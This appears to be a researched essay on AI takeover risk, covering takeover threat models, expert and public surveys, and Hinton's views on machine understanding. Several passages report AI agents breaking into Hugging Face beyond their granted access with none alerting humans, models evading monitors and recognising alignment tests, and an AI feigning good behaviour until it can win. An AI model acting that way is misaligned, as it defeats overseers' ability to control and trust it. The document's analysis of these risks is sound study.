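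They concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, access to important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they didn't stop it, and the ability to keep itself running without human maintainers. AI is probably furthest from the last, because people still do nearly all the maintenance. However, a takeover would require less than extinction, because an AI that kept people around to run the power stations, as in the outcome Hinton described, wouldn't need to maintain itself.

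### Is capability the same as power?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that warnings about superintelligence confuse capability with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and think what matters is how much power people let it have. A company can buy a capable model and still restrict what it can access, monitor its actions and require approval for important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to do so, and to trust AI with serious decisions only after it has proved reliable in smaller ones.

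They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The charity result is some evidence against this prediction, because donors give up money, but most donors would hardly say they had acted against their interests.

Katja Grace argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that intelligence brings people less power than the argument for AI risk assumes. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force. People came to dominate other animals by accumulating knowledge and cooperating, and a single clever person without a society achieves little. Grace also objected that the same reasoning implies companies would have taken over the world, which they have not, since a large company is more capable than any one person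 and has goals that don't quite match human welfare.

The comparison with Mensa is weak, because the gap between a clever person and an average one may be tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superhuman AI. Grace's points about accumulated knowledge and cooperation are stronger, but AI systems have both. They learn from most of what people have written, and they can work with their own copies.

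Companies are a better comparison. Their employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to a journalist, and rivals and governments of similar strength can restrain them from outside. Copies of an AI might not restrain one another as employees do. Hundreds of agents joined the July break-in, and none told a human. Companies that faced no rival or government of similar strength have sometimes taken over. The East India Company, with its own army, ruled much of India until 1858.

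The July incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it suggests that capability can bring some power that nobody granted. OpenAI had not given its agents access to Hugging Face, but they were skilled enough at hacking to get in. Hugging Face then shut them out, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from competent defenders.

### Defenders with AI of their own

People who want to stop an AI can use other AI systems to look for weaknesses, watch its actions and read its reasoning. There is some evidence that this works. In an August 2025 experiment described in METR's *Notes*, Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa found that models from three leading companies struggled to evade such monitors, but a follow-up that October found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors. Testing models before release may also be becoming less useful. In November 2026, Uzay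 Girit and two colleagues reported that recent models can increasingly tell tests of their alignment from tests of their skills, often because the situation looks fake.

Defenders also need AI that is nearly as good as the attacker's. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that they run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can. If one of those models were the attacker, the best available monitor might well be a copy of it. The copy would be able to recognize the original's methods, but it might also have the same goals.

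### Sudden and slow takeovers

Which of these obstacles matter depends on how a takeover would happen. In a sudden takeover, an AI gains a decisive lead and uses it before anyone can respond. In a slow one, AI systems collect money, access and responsibility over years, until people can no longer take these back.

| Obstacle | Sudden takeover | Slow takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of robots and factories | Severe, because the AI has only the machines that already exist | Shrinks, because people build more of them for profit |
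| Human-run power and chips | Severe, unless the AI can make people go on working | Shrinks as their operators automate |
| Resistance to persuasion | Matters for the few people who could stop it | Matters less, because AI that does good work earns trust |
| Defenders with AI | Strong, unless one system is far ahead | Have years to act, but may see nothing to act against |

A sudden takeover would almost certainly require recursive self-improvement, since without it rivals would be close behind. Even then, the AI would be highly intelligent, but people would still run the factories. Those who fear a sudden takeover have to assume that intelligence can make up for a lack of machines, either by finding much faster ways to build them or by controlling the people who run them. Nobody has shown that it can, and there are no examples of it among today's systems.

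A slow takeover does not require that assumption. Every robot that a car maker installs for its own reasons makes AI a little less dependent on people. Much the same happens when influence passes to AI that has no hostile aims, but in a slow takeover some of the systems would be secretly seeking power. They would have to hide this for years, through many audits and replacements by newer models, and a single exposed case could turn governments and customers against them all.

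An AI could also combine the two, behaving well while people make it more powerful and turning on them only when it expects to win. Its good record in small matters would then reveal little about how it would act in large ones, yet Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to rely on such records. They regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after releasing a system. Investigators were able to read the July agents' plans in their written reasoning, but such evidence is useful only as long as models keep writing their plans down.

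## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Hinton told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI taking over, but called this "a wild guess". In 2024 he had said that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, but that he gave a lower number because many other researchers were less worried.

People in the field call such a number a "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Several more became public in September 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic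 researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of people permanently losing control in the very near term.

Shendruk objects that these figures aren't based on data, and that a percentage makes a wild claim sound authoritative. An insurer can work out the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there are no records of earlier encounters with superhuman AI on which to base any of these figures. The figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk's article changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which is several years sooner. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries about this, because a warning that AI could kill everyone by some date is not a prediction that it will.

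We have no past cases to count, but we can improve on one person's guess by breaking the question into smaller ones or by asking many informed people.

### Carlsmith's 5 per cent

Carlsmith gave a probability to each of his six steps, starting with the possibility of building such systems by 2070. Since each step assumes the ones before it, multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of all six:

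0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Doubling both of the 0.40 factors, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, quadruples the estimated risk to about 20 per cent. AI has advanced much faster since 2021 than most people expected, but raising the first factor, which covers when capable AI arrives, from 0.65 to 0.95 increases the estimate only to 7.5 per cent. The estimate depends more on whether developers can align AI, and whether people could stop it if alignment failed, than on when capable AI arrives.

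Carlsmith published the 5 per cent estimate in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Both figures cover only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, so they leave out the misuse of AI by dictators or terrorists.

One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too low a result. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and cites a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth is much better than even.

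Carlsmith's steps may be connected in the same way. Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard to control, and the two steps he rated at 0.40 each have a 10 per cent chance if it is easy and a 70 per cent chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but the chance of both is 25 per cent, the average of 1 and 49, whereas 0.40 × 0.40 gives only 16. Once we learn that alignment is difficult, AI is probably hard to control, so we should raise the second 0.40 to about 0.63, which would bring Carlsmith's total to 8 per cent. His method is sound, because he did mean each factor to take the earlier steps into account. The objection is that people rarely adjust enough when they do this in their heads. Davila Montenegro also warns that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked.

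People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 1. If six steps each have a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all six happen is 53 per cent. A cautious person who gives each step 80 per cent would put the chance of all six at 26 per cent.

But the same method can also exaggerate the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, needs many things to go right. If it needs six, and we give each a 70 per cent chance, our chance of survival is only 12 per cent. Whichever outcome we break into steps will tend to look unlikely, so it helps to do the calculation for both survival and catastrophe.

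### What AI researchers answered

The best-known survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 per cent of them put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

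About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. Many of the pessimists also gave extremely good outcomes a real chance. The typical respondent was very uncertain, which a single p(doom) figure doesn't show.

Researchers at University College London objected that this way of asking treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how much their worries differ. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), they instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They used 4,260 replies and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic.

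| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers worry far more about how people use AI than about extinction, but adds that the 3 per cent figure leaves out related worries. These appear in some answers about advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment. Including them brings the total to at most 12 per cent, since one answer could count under several topics.

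The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But the London survey makes the higher answers harder to take at face value. Someone firmly convinced that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone would probably mention it when asked for their main worry, so many of the people who gave Grace and colleagues such a number may have been expressing a vague unease.

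Both surveys took place before agents could do long tasks, and opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since a researcher might favour a slowdown because of a 1 per cent risk of extinction or out of concern about jobs. The figure also combines those who want to slow development with those who want to stop it.

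### Officials and foreign policy experts

People who work on national security have begun to give probabilities too. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 Americans, most of them current or former government officials, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The survey ended six days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in.

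They were much less worried about mass death. Only 26 per cent put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 at 10 per cent or more, and most put extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the press release for the survey, describes the loss of control scenario as one with "no way to regain it". If respondents understood it that way, many of them expect something closer to disempowerment than to extinction, but some may have counted an agent that escapes for a few days. The press release misreports the main result as 33 per cent of respondents expecting a loss of control, when 33 per cent was the probability that the median respondent gave.

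The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, gives no probability of catastrophe among the main results. Only 5 per cent of the experts expected institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These experts see weak governance, which would make several of Carlsmith's steps more likely, but the survey did not cover those steps.

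### Experts and superforecasters

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at predicting. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events a year or two away. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all causes combined, and the full report gives separate results for AI. The organisers now question a regular panel, whose answers from spring 2026 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years.

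| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| 2022: extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| 2022: catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| 2022: extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2026: AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| 2026: year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

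In 2022 the experts thought an AI catastrophe was about six times as likely as the superforecasters did. By 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected less of AI than the experts did. They were slightly more inclined to expect a serious AI accident, and they expected faster progress on software. But the accident in question was one that kills 50 people, which is very different from a takeover.

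Talking does little to bring the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group gave an existential catastrophe caused by AI a 20 per cent chance by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The most useful one was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that question would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

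The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The sceptics mostly expected the worst outcomes to take much longer, which would leave people more time to prevent them.

### Wording and who replies

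Grace and colleagues found that small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on the answers. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question added that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent, though a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

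Wording had an even larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of dates. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Even for tasks alone, the 50 per cent mark was 17 years away when researchers named the year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. If wording can move a date by decades, we shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

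The people who agree to answer may also differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers to take their survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many other sceptics also declined, the survey's risk estimates are too high. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but sceptics within each group could still have been less willing to reply.

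The London survey has a similar problem. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed replies from about 4 per cent of the people invited, and we know little about what worries the rest. The response rate they give, 7.6 per cent, is the share who started the survey.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found their respondents through professional networks, and acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important issue. The survey received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. We therefore can't treat the 33 per cent as the view of American officials in general, though the answers aren't necessarily wrong.

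The word "expert" also covers many kinds of people. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier report on the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now uses, counts 277 experts, of whom only 63 were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

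### What can such numbers support?

We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10 per cent chance of rain. We can't test extinction forecasts this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and we don't know how far their skill extends to unprecedented events decades away.

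Their record on AI is also poor so far. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025. A forecaster who misjudges the speed of progress may still be right about extinction, but experts do think faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 would be either slow, making AI a capable assistant, or rapid, making it match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work. The median chance they gave of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent in the slow case and 10 per cent in the rapid one.

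This comparison is more informative than either number alone, because a person whose estimates are all too high or too low can still be right that rapid progress would make a catastrophe several times more likely. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two cases equally likely would put the overall risk at 6 per cent.

The panel's own figure for rapid progress, 23 per cent in 2025, shouldn't replace that even chance. As a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* explains, the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, not how likely rapid progress was. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

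Rough numbers are enough for some decisions. A 0.4 per cent chance of extinction, the superforecasters' figure from 2022, means about 32 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. A government that took even this low estimate seriously would have good reason to pay for safety research and test the most capable models. Stopping AI development would have much greater downsides, such as delayed medical treatments, so that decision depends heavily on whether the risk is 0.4 or 20 per cent, which can't be determined from the surveys.

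The probability of a catastrophe also doesn't determine how much risk to accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents what chance of a catastrophe society should tolerate in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35 per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, 12 per cent set it at 20 per cent or higher, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to set one. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and the limit, 45 per cent put the risk above their limit and 16 per cent chose the same range for both.

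## How worried is the public, and about what?

Most Americans say AI worries them, but hardly any call it the country's most important problem. When pollsters give them a list of dangers, they pick job losses more often than AI escaping human control. So the public can seem afraid or unafraid, depending on the question. Most of the detailed polling comes from the United States.

### How many people are concerned

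In June 2026, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

The concerned group made up 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of its growth since then came between December 2022 and August 2023, according to the survey dates in Pew Research Center (2026). ChatGPT became popular in those months, and Hinton began his warnings. The figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, even though AI has become far more capable.

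That stability hides large changes within age groups. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 16 points in two years among adults under 30 and fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64. Most young adults use chatbots, so a lack of experience with them doesn't explain their worry.

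The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, got a similar overall result that month when it asked 1,007 likely voters whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about the risks. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 56 per cent were more concerned and 18 per cent more excited. The age gap was much wider than Pew found, with 41 per cent of voters under 35 more concerned, against 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Pew's age figures are probably better, because Pew recruits its panel at random, whereas the institute used online panels that anyone can join.

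Other questions produce quite different totals. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Gallup and Bentley University asked this year about AI's effects in general, nearly 40 per cent said it does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The increase followed two years of improving attitudes.

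In July HarrisX polled 2,011 registered voters and found that 56 per cent had a favourable view of AI, according to Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*. A month earlier, the AI Policy Institute had found the same percentage to be more concerned than excited. The two results are compatible, because someone can like a tool that saves them an hour a day and still worry about where it will lead.

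### How high AI ranks among other problems

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list of answers, so people have to think of AI themselves. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category for the advancement of computers and technology, which may include answers that aren't about AI, got 1 per cent or less in every month from April to October 2026.

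This is consistent with Pew's 52 per cent, because Pew's respondents only had to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement, while Gallup's had to put AI ahead of prices, immigration and the government. Gallup's question also misses some people who take AI seriously. A worker who expects a chatbot to replace them may answer "unemployment", and someone who fears a catastrophe in 2040 may not consider it a problem facing the country today. The 1 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people worry about AI, but it shows how rarely AI is the first thing on their minds.

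In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74 per cent of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

Gallup asked much the same question in 107 countries between March and October 2025, interviewing about 1,000 people in each. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that people in most countries named the economy first, but Americans named politics. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the top concerns worldwide.

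Stated concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew has surveyed than in the United States (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Judging by American polls alone would therefore probably overstate how worried the world is.

### What people fear most

Anthropic paid for the largest survey of specific fears. In November and December 2025, the pollster YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over which of 20 possible harms concerned them, and how much. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the share who were at least "somewhat worried" about each harm. Job loss came first at 64 per cent, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent).

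More people worried about criminals, terrorists or governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic's summary gives no percentage for this last fear, but at least a quarter of people had some concern about each harm on the list, and fewer than half were worried about any given harm outside the top three. So between a quarter and a half of Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI going rogue, though that phrase could mean anything from an agent that ignores an instruction to human extinction.

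A poll by the AI Policy Institute found far more worry about much the same danger. 84 per cent agreed that there is a serious risk of people losing control of increasingly powerful AI, and that Congress should make sure somebody deals with it, while 7 per cent disagreed.

Several things could explain the difference. The institute's statement combines two claims, and someone who only thinks Congress should look into the matter may well agree with both. People also tend to agree with pollsters' statements, particularly when agreeing has no consequences for them. Anthropic asked respondents about their own worries, and people can think a risk is serious without worrying about it, as many do with earthquakes. Still, the institute publishes its full wording, and YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. The 84 per cent is good evidence that few Americans dismiss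 the risk, but it does little to show that most of them are afraid.

Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, about the reasons people give for their concern. The two that stood out were that AI will erode human abilities and that people can't control it. The second sounds like Hinton's worry, but people who give it may only mean that companies release AI faster than governments can regulate it.

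In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans how AI would affect 13 areas of life over ten years. About 69 per cent expected harm to privacy, 61 per cent to children's safety online and 58 per cent to jobs, while 57 per cent expected AI to benefit medical research. Loss of control was not one of the 13 areas, so these results don't show how that fear ranks against the others.

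Fear of job losses appears in every poll that asks about it. Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found 70 per cent, and CBS News found in May that majorities of both younger and older Americans agreed.

But many of these people expect the losses to fall on others. In Annenberg's survey from February and March, 29 per cent of adults, or about four in ten of those with jobs, worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. Another 41 per cent were not worried, and the remaining 30 per cent were not working.

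### The expectations gap

People who doubt that AI will ever be very capable have little reason to fear that it will take over. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what the American public and Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

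The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve.

Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes two surveys from August 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those people out of the percentages, so the 39 per cent who expected a Nobel-level discovery were about 31 to 34 per cent of everyone asked. The staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know".

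Anthropic's staff may know more about where AI is heading, since they build it and use it every day. But they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and many of them will profit if it comes. Their answers are weak evidence about what AI will do by 2030, but good evidence of how differently people close to the technology see the next few years. The public may be moving towards their view. When Morning Consult repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the figure had risen from 39 to 44 per cent.

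It is less clear that higher expectations would make people more afraid. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, which suggests that higher expectations would increase fear. But experts outside Anthropic combine high expectations with optimism. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI experts expect generative AI to assist with 80 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10 per cent. Yet 73 per cent of the experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, against 23 per cent of the public.

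### Did July 2026 change anyone's mind?

The break-in at Hugging Face gave the public a real example of AI agents escaping their developer's control. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, as Fatimah reported. The Pew and AI Policy Institute surveys had ended in June, and Annenberg's ended two days before the disclosure.

Nobody seems to have asked the same question about losing control of AI shortly before and after that date. Two polls come close, but neither is conclusive.

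- Gallup's July interviews also ended two days before the disclosure, as Gallup (2026) records. The share who named technology as the most important problem was below half a per cent in July and 1 per cent from August to October. A change that small could easily be chance.
- Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares late 2024 with August 2026. Both times, 46 per cent of Americans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. But an earlier rise could have hidden a fall in July. The parties also changed places, with confidence dropping from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rising from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans.

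The Gallup figures rule out a large jump in the number of people who consider AI the country's biggest problem, but they don't measure whether people who already worried about AI now worry more about losing control of it.

Opinion can move quickly when AI affects people where they live. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people in both the spring and summer of 2026. In the full samples, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share who thought AI would be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change within the margin of error.

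### Support for slowing AI

In Anthropic's survey, 27 per cent of respondents put slowing AI development among the top three steps for ensuring that AI benefits humanity. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47 per cent) or putting safety ahead of growth (44 per cent). Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government.

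The AI Policy Institute found much stronger support for restraint when it asked people whether they agreed with a statement. About 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The institute also had voters choose between policies, including a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe.

| Choice offered | For the ban | For the alternative | Not sure |
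|---|---|---|---|
| The ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| The ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Sixty-three per cent of voters preferred a ban when the alternative was to do nothing, but only 21 per cent did when they could choose standards instead. Most voters evidently want somebody to keep AI under control. But the institute described the standards as including safeguards to stop AI from evading human control. Voters who assumed they would work had little reason to want a ban as well, so the poll doesn't show what those voters would choose if they thought the safeguards might fail.

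## Is the public too little afraid?

Hinton thinks the public should be more afraid of an AI takeover. In the abstract of a lecture announced in MIT CSAIL's *Living with Alien Beings*, he promises to "speculate on why the public is not more scared of this". The announcement is undated, but Hinton gave a lecture with the same title in Ontario on 29 January 2026, according to Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings* (2026). He also spoke at MIT on 26 May, though it is unclear whether that was his first talk there. MIT IMES's *Judith Richter Lecture* gives nearly the same abstract for the May talk, which was titled "Are We Creating Alien Beings?"

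Hinton thinks the public fears AI too little because people believe that language models are "just stochastic parrots" and that AI cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. Anyone who believes both will find a takeover hard to imagine, because a machine that only strings words together and has no desires seems to have no reason to take control.

### Parrots and proteins

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that combines words according to how often they occur together in its training text, without understanding what they mean.

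In the Ontario lecture, as summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton replies that models don't store sentences to recombine. They turn each word into a long list of numbers that represent its features, then adjust those features to suit the surrounding words. The word "bank" starts out with features of both a riverside and a business, and a nearby "loan" strengthens the business features. Hinton compares this to protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids bends until the parts that attract each other lie side by side. A model similarly adjusts the features of its words until they fit together. In his view, understanding a sentence consists of this process, for people as well as models.

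He also cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's claim that language models could not tell "John is easy to please" from "John is eager to please". In the first sentence somebody else pleases John, while in the second John pleases others. Chatbots easily explain the difference, but that alone proves little, because linguists have discussed this pair for sixty years and the training text contains many explanations of it. Current chatbots also handle new sentences of the same kind, which they can't have copied.

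Many people take the fact that models make things up as a sign that models understand nothing. Hinton answers that people make things up too. John Dean, a White House lawyer, testified in 1973 about meetings with President Nixon without knowing that Nixon had taped them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the tapes. Dean had described meetings that never took place and attributed remarks to the wrong people, although he was trying to tell the truth.

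Bender could accept all this and still say that a system trained on text has no connection to the things the text is about. That is a serious question about meaning, but the lack of such a connection would do little to protect us. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July found weaknesses in the company's systems, whether or not they understood the word "server" as we do. Hinton is right that the parrot view is a poor reason to feel safe, but he only speculates about how many people feel safe because of it.

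### The robot and the prism

Hinton's argument about experience is more contentious. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he rejects the idea that the mind is an inner theatre and experiences are things in it that only their owner can see. Philosophers often call the felt qualities of such experiences "qualia".

Suppose a drunk man says he sees little pink elephants. On the theatre view, there is something pink and elephant-like in his mind, and philosophers can ask what it is made of. NetEase quotes Hinton calling this view "complete nonsense". He thinks the man is saying that his senses are misleading him, and that they would be accurate if there were little pink elephants in front of him. The elephants would be ordinary physical animals if they existed, so nobody needs to explain what mental elephants are made of.

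Hinton then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. It points correctly at an object in front of it until somebody puts a prism in front of the camera, which bends the light and makes the chatbot point to the wrong place. When it learns about the prism, the chatbot says that the object is really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it to one side. According to Hinton, the chatbot is using the words exactly as we do, so we have no reason to deny that it had the experience.

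He tells people who feel sure they know what "subjective experience" means that they can use words well and still have a wrong theory of them. His example is "horizontal" and "vertical". If we threw thousands of thin rods into the air so that they pointed in random directions, about 115 times as many would be within one degree of horizontal as within one degree of vertical, though most people would guess that the numbers were about equal. The difference arises because a horizontal rod can point in any compass direction, but there is only one way to be vertical.

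Most philosophers who write about consciousness would not accept the conclusion about the robot so easily. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they're talking about on A.I. consciousness* defends a view close to Hinton's, but concedes that Dennett's position is an outlier and recommends Thomas Nagel and David Chalmers for the more common view. Chalmers argues that we could explain how a brain detects an object, notices a mistake and reports it, and still not know why any of this feels like something. The prism story covers those same three steps, so a critic can accept all of it and still deny that the robot felt anything.

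The robot also learned to talk about experience from people who have experiences, so it might say the same words without having any experiences itself. Hinton's account suits illusions better than pain, since a man with toothache can be completely right about the state of his tooth and still be in pain.

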